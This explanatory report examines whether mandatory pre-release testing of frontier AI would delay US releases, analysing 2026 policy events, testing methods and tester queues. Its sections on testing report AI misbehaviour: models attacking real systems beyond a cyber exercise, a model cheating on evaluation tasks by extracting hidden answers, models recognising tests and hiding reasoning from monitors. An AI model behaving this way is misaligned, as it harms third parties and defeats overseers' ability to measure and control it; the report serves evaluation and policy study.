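# Would mandatory testing of frontier AI delay releases and cost the United States its lead?

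## What is the argument that mandatory testing would cost the United States its lead?

Under proposals for mandatory testing of frontier AI, the most capable models would legally have to be tested for dangerous abilities before companies could offer them to the public. Opponents in the United States object that this would slow American companies down and let Chinese ones catch up. President Donald Trump gave a version of this argument on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an executive order on reviewing new models before release, even though the order would not have made the review compulsory.

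A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available. The newest versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are examples. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or developing a weapon, or can cause such harm by itself. Two sets of these tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, measure whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. In a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song writes that frontier agents can now do this.

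Testing is pre-release if it happens before the public can use the model, and external if someone other than the developer does it. Much testing already happens without any law requiring it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also reports that several companies voluntarily share their best models with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (renamed CAISSI in 2026). The dispute is over how much safety and delay a legal requirement would add.

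### The cancelled signing

The May order grew out of alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model so capable at hacking that the company limited its release. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), describes a leaked draft. Most of it concerned the government's own computer networks. One section told agencies to design a process for developers to ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then let the government and selected partners examine the model before release, so that they could find and patch vulnerabilities in advance. Kahn puts this pre-release period at up to 90 days. The drafters anticipated the obvious objection and wrote that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance.

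The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he disliked certain aspects of the order and that the United States was leading China and everybody else. He said he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead".

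David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had called him that morning. According to the press accounts that Kahn draws on, Sacks argued that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice and slow the release of new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Kahn adds that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies developing advanced models, made similar calls. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the order, as did a group in the administration that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had gone further that same week, asking for government testing and approval of powerful models before release.

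Some of this account is better supported than the rest. Trump's own words are on the record, and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), published the same day, attributed the postponement to concern about the lead, based on those words. The descriptions of what was said in the phone calls come from unnamed people. Sacks had reportedly sat in on briefings about the order earlier in the week and said he would not oppose it, which fits poorly with the later call. One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein also gave a different motive, that Trump "just hates regulation". If that source is right, the lead over China was more a justification for the postponement than its cause, though it could still be a good justification. Trump signed a revised order, also voluntary, on 2 June.

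### Six claims in a row

Nobody in the May episode set the argument out in full. Pieced together from what Trump, Sacks and other critics said, and applied to testing that the law requires, it runs roughly like this:

1. A credible test of a frontier model takes a long time.
2. That time comes on top of what the developer would have spent before release anyway.
3. The resulting delay costs the developer sales, or slows its progress towards the next model.
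4. Rivals, above all in China, face no comparable delay.
5. The American lead therefore shrinks by an amount that matters.
6. That loss outweighs the harm that testing would prevent.

The argument needs all six links to hold, and each can fail separately. A two-month test might add no delay, because the developer would have spent those two months on its own checks anyway. China might make its own companies wait too. Losing three weeks matters less to a country that leads by a year than to one that leads by a month.

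The claim about sales and progress combines two kinds of delay. A release delay postpones the day the public can use a model, while a development delay postpones work on the next one. Suppose a company releases six models in a row and a test holds each of them back by two weeks. If its researchers carry on with the next model during the test, every release, including the sixth, comes two weeks late. If they have to stop and wait each time, the sixth comes twelve weeks late. Frazier and Rozenshtein, setting out the opponents' case, describe a "compounding cost" of slowing American AI development, a phrase that fits the second situation much better than the first. A release delay can also slow development, because sales pay for chips and staff, but this effect is weaker than that of making researchers wait.

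What counts as "an amount that matters" also depends on why the lead is valuable. Trump's slogan in September was that whoever wins AI wins. Read literally, this means only the order of finishing counts, so a smaller lead does no harm as long as the United States stays ahead. Someone who thinks every month of advantage has value, for military planning or for export markets, would count any reduction in the lead as a loss.

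The argument also depends on how one weighs the harms. Frazier and Rozenshtein grant that a person can sincerely believe the security gain from early government access is small compared with the harm from lost speed. They disagree because of the cyber threats that frontier models pose, but allow that reasonable people may differ. An opponent who thinks the probability of harm from these models is near zero hardly needs the rest of the argument, since on that view even a cheap test is a waste. But that view needs its own evidence, which figures about delay can't provide.

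Sacks's worry that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory is separate from the argument about delay, because it is a reason to oppose voluntary review even if that review delays nothing. It has much less force against a proposal that is mandatory from the start, although a critic could still fear that a narrow duty to test would widen over the years into something like a general licence.

### How much delay a test adds

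The first two claims are easy to run together. A newspaper reader who hears of a 90-day review will probably picture a model arriving 90 days late. What matters for the lead is the added delay, meaning the days by which a testing requirement moves a release beyond the date the developer would have chosen anyway. In the simplest case:

D = max(0, W + T − P)

Here D is the added delay, W is the time the developer waits for a tester to become free, and T is the time the test takes. P is the time between having a near-final model and releasing it that the developer would spend anyway on its own safety checks, bug fixes, and preparing the servers and the launch. The formula assumes that the developer asks for a tester on the day the near-final model exists, and that testing and the developer's own preparations can happen at the same time.

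In a hypothetical case, a tester becomes free after 5 days and needs 20 more, and the developer would have spent 35 days on preparation regardless. W + T is 25 and P is 35, so testing ends ten days before the planned release and D is zero. (The formula uses "max" because the ten spare days do not bring the launch forward.) If testers are scarce, the developer might instead wait 30 days for a 30-day test, having planned to release after 25. D is then 30 + 30 − 25, or 35 days. With no queue the same test would have added only 5 days, so the shortage of testers accounts for 30 of the 35 days of delay in this example.

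The same calculation applies to the 90 days in the May draft. If a reviewer used the whole period and the developer needed 40 days for its own preparations, the added delay would be 50 days. It would reach 90 only if P were zero, meaning the developer would otherwise have released the model as soon as it was nearly finished. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that a company taking part in a 90-day review "ships later than one that doesn't". That is likely with a period this long, but it does not hold for every period. They also cite Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models within three months. If all six had arrived for review at once, W could have grown quickly.

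P deserves some suspicion too, because the developer chooses it. A company in a hurry can cut its own preparations, and the same 30-day test then delays it more than it would delay a careful rival. Some evidence suggests that companies do hurry. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster model testing and that the model did not get the proper security checks. Added delay is measured relative to the preparation a developer would have done anyway, which may be less than it should have done.

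The formula does not cover two cases. If a rule allowed testing only on the finished product, after all other preparations, nothing would overlap and D would be W + T. And if a test finds a serious fault, repairing it also takes time. Whether that time counts as delay caused by the test is a matter of judgement, because without the test the developer might have found the fault and stopped to fix it anyway, or missed it and released a dangerous model on schedule.

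### Company heads ask for a slower pace

During 2026 several leaders of the companies that would bear the delay moved toward supporting mandatory testing. In June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed requiring qualified third parties to test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would have the power to block a model that failed. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft.

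*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July and signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that deliberately slowing automated AI research would require. The signatories say they are asking because every company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He argued that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, so progress could outrun anyone's understanding of it. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent,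 employee-like access, and asked for coordination first among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment. Musk also agreed, which is striking if he did lobby against a voluntary review in May. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, counts leaders at Google among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown.

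Speaking in Ireland on 13 September, Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. The next day he wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. In the post, quoted in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026), he also described a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

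Sacks replied that the company heads set the pace themselves, and that if they did not want superintelligence, the easiest course was to agree not to build it (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He is partly right, but a company that stops alone mostly loses its customers to competitors, and an agreement among competitors to stop may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver.

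Amodei maintains that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead. The commercial claim is fairly easy to accept for American competitors, since none would overtake another if all of them waited. The claim about the lead is harder to accept because an agreement among companies in democracies would not bind Chinese developers. The United States would keep its lead only if Chinese developers also slowed down or if the lead were long enough that it could lose part of it and still be ahead. The first reactions were not promising. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy.

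The company heads' support does not prove that testing causes little delay. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) points out that the companies know most about their systems but also have a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. A rule that delays everyone may suit a large firm that already has a testing department. Slowing development is also a much bigger request than testing before release, because it is meant to take time, whereas testing adds a delay of D, which may be zero. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for resisting both slower development and testing.

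### The law at the end of 2026

No US federal law requires testing a frontier model before release. The June order offers a voluntary framework, and companies have signed a nonbinding accord with the White House. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are all laws that Amodei groups together as transparency legislation. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (*Transformer*, December 2026) counted three major proposals in Congress, none of them law. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

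In the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed at the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in December) promised controls to monitor what their models can do, staff with the authority to act on the findings, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed to a set of dated commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum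 internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first compliance review by the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and none of the listed commitments mentions the release of a model.

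## How long does a credible test for dangerous capabilities take?

The opponents' first claim, that a credible test takes a long time, is true of only some methods. A program can put thousands of questions to a model in a few hours. METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, spent about two weeks testing each of two recent models before their release. Trials in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with a model's help take months.

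A test is credible here if its result gives a regulator or a company's board good reason to release a model or hold it back. By that standard, it takes less time to show that a model has a dangerous capability than to show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has shown that it can. If it fails, either it lacks the ability or the tester did not find the right way to bring it out, and most of the testing time goes to working out which.

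### Question sets and cyber challenges

The fastest method is a fixed set of questions with known answers, for example on why a step in growing a virus has failed. The tester sends the questions to the model through an API (a connection that lets software use the model), and a program marks the replies. Once the set exists, the questions can run in parallel, so speed depends mainly on computing power. A high score suggests that the model has knowledge a weapons maker would need, but it doesn't show whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory. The score may not even be a sign of understanding if the answers were on the internet and in the model's training data.

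Cyber challenges take more work to build. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester sets up a simulated network, hides a piece of data (the flag) in it, gives the model hacking tools and checks whether it retrieves the flag. The check is instant, but it doesn't show how the model got it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran such a challenge 43 times on Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its account on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis 80 days later.

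Reviewing what a model did in a test can easily take longer than running the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which its models might have reached the open internet. It found three break-ins to real systems and disclosed them on 30 July. To disclose quickly, it had left the search to AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and by 9 September the company had found nothing else of similar severity.

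A cyber test may not need to take six weeks, because a score is a good measure of whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic spent the six weeks checking whether its models had done anything else in the process. That matters for safety, but a law on dangerous capabilities might not cover it.

### Longer tasks for AI agents

METR's best-known method compares models with people. Skilled contractors work through a set of software tasks, so that METR knows how long each one takes a human. The model then attempts the same tasks as an agent, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

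p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR publishes h, the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In November 2025 METR put h at 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and the 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of roughly 0.8 and a success rate of about 29% on tasks that take a person eight hours. The horizon measures the human labour that a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone, as one of the method's creators explains in a note on the method's limitations from METR (2026).

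This test took about two weeks, according to METR's day-by-day account. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and a second version on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second version as final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally run everything again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on the 19th. METR produced all the results in the report after the warning, except those labelled as coming from the early version, so the main measurement, on 170 tasks, took a week at most.

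METR could work that fast because the tasks and the human times already existed. Anyone using the method for the first time would have to write the tasks, find contractors and wait for them to finish, which is slow when a single task takes a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. METR itself had very few tasks of that length in 2025. It ran two of them and marked the results by hand. (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed both, in five attempts at each.)

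Much of the remaining work was checking that the score wasn't too low. Part of this was elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. METR tried two other scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and memory to act as an agent, and both seemed to do worse than its own. It allowed the model 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt and found little benefit beyond 5 million. It also found seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs, and calculated that excluding them would raise the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and people confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as successes would have given a horizon of about 3 hours 48 minutes. None of these adjustments changed METR's conclusion, and the adjusted horizons fell within its 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

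Seven months later the same approach failed. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure, if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these measurements robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Another two weeks of the same runs would probably have produced more cheating. METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat at, and it has to build those before a new model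 arrives.

METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days in September 2026 and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR described the evaluation, which addressed whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, as preliminary. It did not assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties.

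There are other reasons to doubt the longer tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions, so models have probably seen them in training. HCAST supplied 90 of the 170 tasks in the November 2025 test, but it is unclear how many of the tasks with public solutions are in the part that METR uses. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

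### Expert red-teaming and tests of safeguards

Red-teaming means having skilled people attack a system or try to misuse it. For a biological risk, the tester recruits specialists, checks that they can be trusted with dangerous material, and gives them a version of the model that does not refuse. The specialists spend days or weeks trying to get help with something harmful, then write up what they obtained. Experts notice things that a marking program misses, such as a wrong answer that would be useful with one small correction. But two experts may rate the same answer differently, and finding nothing in a week proves little. Recruitment and vetting can take longer than the sessions themselves, but an organisation with a standing team has to do them only once.

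Tests of safeguards use similar people to check whether a model's filters and monitoring stop someone from using its dangerous capabilities. The testers try to get past the safeguards and record what worked and how much effort it took. The developer then makes repairs and the testers try again, so the duration depends heavily on how badly the safeguards did in the first round. In one documented test inside Anthropic, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

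Red-team attacks cannot find every gap. Anthropic has filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A red team attacking the public product would have met working filters, however long it kept trying. Finding the fault required checking which traffic the filters covered.

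### Tests for deception and other tendencies

A model that can deceive its users does not necessarily do so. Propensity tests examine what a model tends to do when it has the chance. Testers place the model in an invented situation where it would benefit from misbehaving, run the scenario many times and examine both its actions and its visible reasoning. METR did a little of this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, running scenarios about blackmail, leaking information and letting a man die ten times each. The model did not take the harmful action in any of the runs.

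Simulated scenarios are quick to run, but working out what a model's good behaviour in them implies about its behaviour in real situations is slow. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic used an automated audit that covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and it had recently added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any so far, and that the testing still has limits.

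Developers and reviewers have tried to test credibly for dangerous capabilities by assembling many kinds of evidence into a written argument, which takes weeks or months. Anthropic (2025) says it finished the main draft of its first report on the risk of sabotage by its own models on 20 August 2025. The final version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came out with METR's review on 28 October, almost ten weeks later. The process was faster for a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March 2026, 29 days after the date of the version it had mainly reviewed.

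METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was broader. METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without their developers' permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report in May. A second exercise ran from August to October, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The 2025 sabotage report and the Frontier Risk Report dealt with models that the companies were already using, so neither held up a launch. Their durations of ten weeks and three months are therefore not estimates of the delay that a pre-release test would cause.

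### Trials with human participants

An uplift study is the most direct way to learn whether a model makes people more dangerous. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, either a dangerous one or a harmless stand-in. Graders then mark the results without knowing which group each person was in.

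The time varies greatly with the task. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those without it. However, writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and each group had only about ten people.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory part in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

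Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Keeping the same volunteers in the laboratory for longer might have raised the number of successes, but the surest remedy was to recruit more people, and a laboratory can hold only so many at once. A developer probably couldn't repeat a trial like this for every release. Its best use is probably to find out how well the cheaper tests predict what people can do, so that later models need only those tests.

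Trials also catch errors that asking people would miss. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) had 16 experienced programmers carry out 246 tasks on software they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made the programmers about 19% slower, but they believed they had been 20% faster.

### Published times compared

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, and Semafor repeated the story in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week. The table compares this with the testing periods that testers have published.

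| Method | Time | Who tested | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests of several kinds | Days, sometimes under a week | Evaluators for OpenAI, as reported by City AM | OpenAI models of early 2025 |
| Cyber challenge, 43 runs | 80 days between the institute's report and the developer's analysis | UK AI Security Institute, then Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Agent tasks with elicitation | Two weeks | METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
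| Five agent tasks | Ten business days | METR | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Attack on monitoring and security | Three weeks | One employee of METR | Anthropic's internal systems |
| Review of a sabotage risk report | 29 days | METR | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Review and revision of a sabotage risk report | Almost ten weeks | Anthropic staff and METR, with Bowman and colleagues revising | Claude models of summer 2025 |
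| Assessment of four companies | One month, and two more before publication | METR | Models in use inside the companies |
| Planning trial | Up to two days per participant | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
| Laboratory trial, 153 people | June to August 2025 | Hong and colleagues | Models of mid-2025 |

These figures don't measure the same thing. METR's ten business days are a period of access, and METR may have spent time before it preparing tasks and after it writing. The 80 days for Mythos 5 are mostly analysis. The ten weeks for the sabotage report include changes that Anthropic made in response to its reviewers. Someone who wants to show that testing is quick can quote the week in which METR ran its 170 tasks, and someone who wants to show that it is slow can quote the ten weeks. Both would be accurate about the number and misleading about T, the length of the test in the formula for added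 delay. (None of the figures includes the wait for a free tester, which is a separate problem.)

City AM reports that testers had days in 2025, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI described those six months as time spent making the model safer, so they include fixing and retraining as well as testing. Nearly every testing method was also new then. The fall from months to days therefore partly reflects a change in what people were counting, and partly, no doubt, better tools. The shorter periods are still a concern. One current tester quoted by City AM called them reckless, and a company under pressure to launch has an obvious motive to stop once it has the automatic scores.

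For a model that resembles its predecessors, about two weeks looks like a fair estimate of T for agent tasks with reasonable elicitation. Question sets and cyber scores take no longer than that. A new method, or a model that defeats an old method, can require months of preparation, but testers can do most of it before the model exists.

### Would more time make the results more credible?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, called the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, where "misaligned" means pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. In METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment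 training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. A few more weeks with the same document would not have changed much, because the reviewers needed different evidence.

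METR had far more evidence for a second assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR saw extensive non-public data and could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so even close access left room for disagreement about whether they had.

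Some older tests can no longer distinguish between models. By February 2026 Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling on most of the company's tests of autonomous research, and it relied instead on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys, and the case of the programmers who misjudged their own speed seems to confirm this. METR added that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

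A deeper problem is that models can recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario from its July incident on newer Claude models and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The newer models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may behave better in general, or only when a situation looks like a test. The institute also found that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower its rate of attack, so a belief that nothing was real cannot fully explain its attacks.

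Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had met a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. According to that model's system card (2026), Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned that it was being tested, so Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. More time would have helped Apollo run those experiments, but they might not have worked. If transcripts of more realistic tests reach the training data, the next model could learn to recognise those tests too.

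Testers have relied on visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working on a problem, to detect problems such as deliberate underperformance. In its 2025 test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked 81 transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none. Its automated monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. In December 2026, however, the UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. It also reported that no other method can yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning. Spending more time reading transcripts is of limited help if the relevant reasoning doesn't appear in them.

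Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests show anything more than that the model learned in training to do well on them. She thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying" safety. That is a fair objection to a law that would require a company to prove its model harmless. It has less force against a requirement to measure whether a model can write working attacks on software, because a working attack demonstrates the ability however the model interprets the situation. A model could still underperform on purpose, but METR considered this unlikely in 2025, partly because the scores agreed with other tests and with what the developer expected.

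Extra weeks of testing would still reduce the chance of missing a capability, though the first one or two would probably bring most of the benefit. With more time, METR could have compared all its scaffolds on the same tasks, which it did not manage in November 2025, and examined the reasoning behind every run instead of a sample. It could also have tested Opus 5.5 on more than five tasks. People could check more of what automatic monitors flag, and more of what they don't.

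More testing time can't make up for a lack of access. In its 2025 test, METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve its performance drastically, but did not verify them independently. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that a traditional pre-release test cannot establish whether models are learning to evade the developer's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic began to give such access in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff company hardware and permissions close to those of its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

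Public release may also be the wrong time for this kind of assessment, because a developer can use a model internally for weeks or months beforehand, and a model that sabotages research or escapes control could do so then. In a progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public launch. METR has run two such exercises. Each took a month or more of work, and no launch had to wait for them.

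## How much waiting would a shortage of testers add?

If every team of testers is busy when a model is ready, the model has to wait, possibly for longer than the test itself takes. This wait is W in the formula for added delay. Neil Chilson counted six releases in three months, and given that pace, Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has the resources to review every model that might queue up in a 90-day window. In the autumn, Google DeepMind alone exceeded that pace. According to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks when it was released on 18 November 2026.

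### Which releases would count

Not every release needs a full test. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 release, in descending order of capability: Sol, Terra and Luna. If testers find nothing alarming in Sol, they probably need only a brief check that Terra and Luna have the same safeguards. A rule requiring a full test of each model would triple the work and reveal little more.

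It is less clear whether a testing rule would cover all of Google's autumn models. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in October, so any rule for frontier models would cover it. Neon came third overall in November, but as a coding agent it scored in line with Anthropic's best models at about half the cost per task. A rule based on coding or hacking ability might therefore cover Neon even if one based on general ability did not.

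Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* explains that the voluntary order Trump signed in June asks developers for up to 30 days of early access, but only to models that meet a classified benchmark. Outsiders therefore can't count how many releases it covers. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports the objection that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers won't know whether the order applies to the model they are training. A developer that learns late that its model is covered can't book a tester early, which could lengthen the wait.

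### Working out the queue

Suppose a rule covers all six of Chilson's models and each occupies one team for 30 days. That makes 180 team-days of work every 90 days, which keeps two teams fully busy. If a model arrived exactly every 15 days and every test took exactly 30, two teams could test them all without any model waiting. But real releases are irregular, and a team that has nothing to test for a week can't save that week for a busier month, so with two teams the queue keeps growing over time.

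For larger numbers of teams, the standard tool is the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges:

a = λs

C = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c−a)

average W = C × s/(c−a)

Here λ is the number of models arriving per day, s is the average length of a test, c is the number of teams, and C is the chance that a model has to wait. In this example a is (6/90) × 30, or 2. With three teams, B is 4 and C is 4/(1 + 2 + 2 + 4), or 4/9, so the average wait is 4/9 × 30, or about 13 days. A fourth team cuts the average wait to about 3 days.

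Waits would vary widely around the average. With three teams, 56% of models would start their test at once, and the other 44% would wait an average of 30 days, which is as long as the test.

The next table gives the average wait in days for the basic case and three variations. In the pairs column, the same number of models arrives per quarter, but always two at a time.

| Teams | 30-day tests | 30-day tests, models arriving in pairs | 30-day tests, half as many models | Two-week tests |
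|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | 196 |
| 2 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

These are long-run averages. A new queue would start out shorter, and the 196-day wait for a single team would take many years to build up. The formula assumes that models arrive independently and at random, and that many tests are short while a few are very long. If every test took exactly 30 days, the average wait with three teams would fall to about 7 days. The formula also assumes that any free team can take the next model, which is optimistic because a specialist in viruses can't take over a test of hacking.

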